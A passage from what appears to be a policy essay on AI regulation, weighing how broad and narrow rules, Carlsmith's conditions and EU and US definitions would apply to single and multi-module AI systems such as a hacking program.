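These figures favour different rules for different purposes. A ban with prison sentences needs to cover few harmless systems, which is a reason to require a combination of traits. A duty to run further tests does much less damage when applied to the wrong system, so a single ability or a large amount of computing power can be enough to trigger it. A regulator could use a broad rule that is easy to apply to select systems for closer review, then use Carlsmith's conditions to decide which of those need strict controls.

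It is still unclear how to treat a group of systems. The EU's general-purpose category would not cover the earlier combination of hacking, forecasting and message-writing programs if each program was narrow. The US ban would cover the hacking program by itself, but it might not cover the four-module chief executive unless officials treated the modules as one system, because no single module obviously has a listed trait. To apply Carlsmith's conditions to the whole group, an inspector would need access to the plans that pass between the modules, but most of these rules focus on models and what they can do.

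If a private group directed a hacking program that made no plans of its own, rules based on autonomy or Property X would miss the program. The US ban would cover the group, because it forbids possessing a system with a precursor trait, whoever does the planning. Ordinary criminal law already forbids the group to use the program for break-ins.
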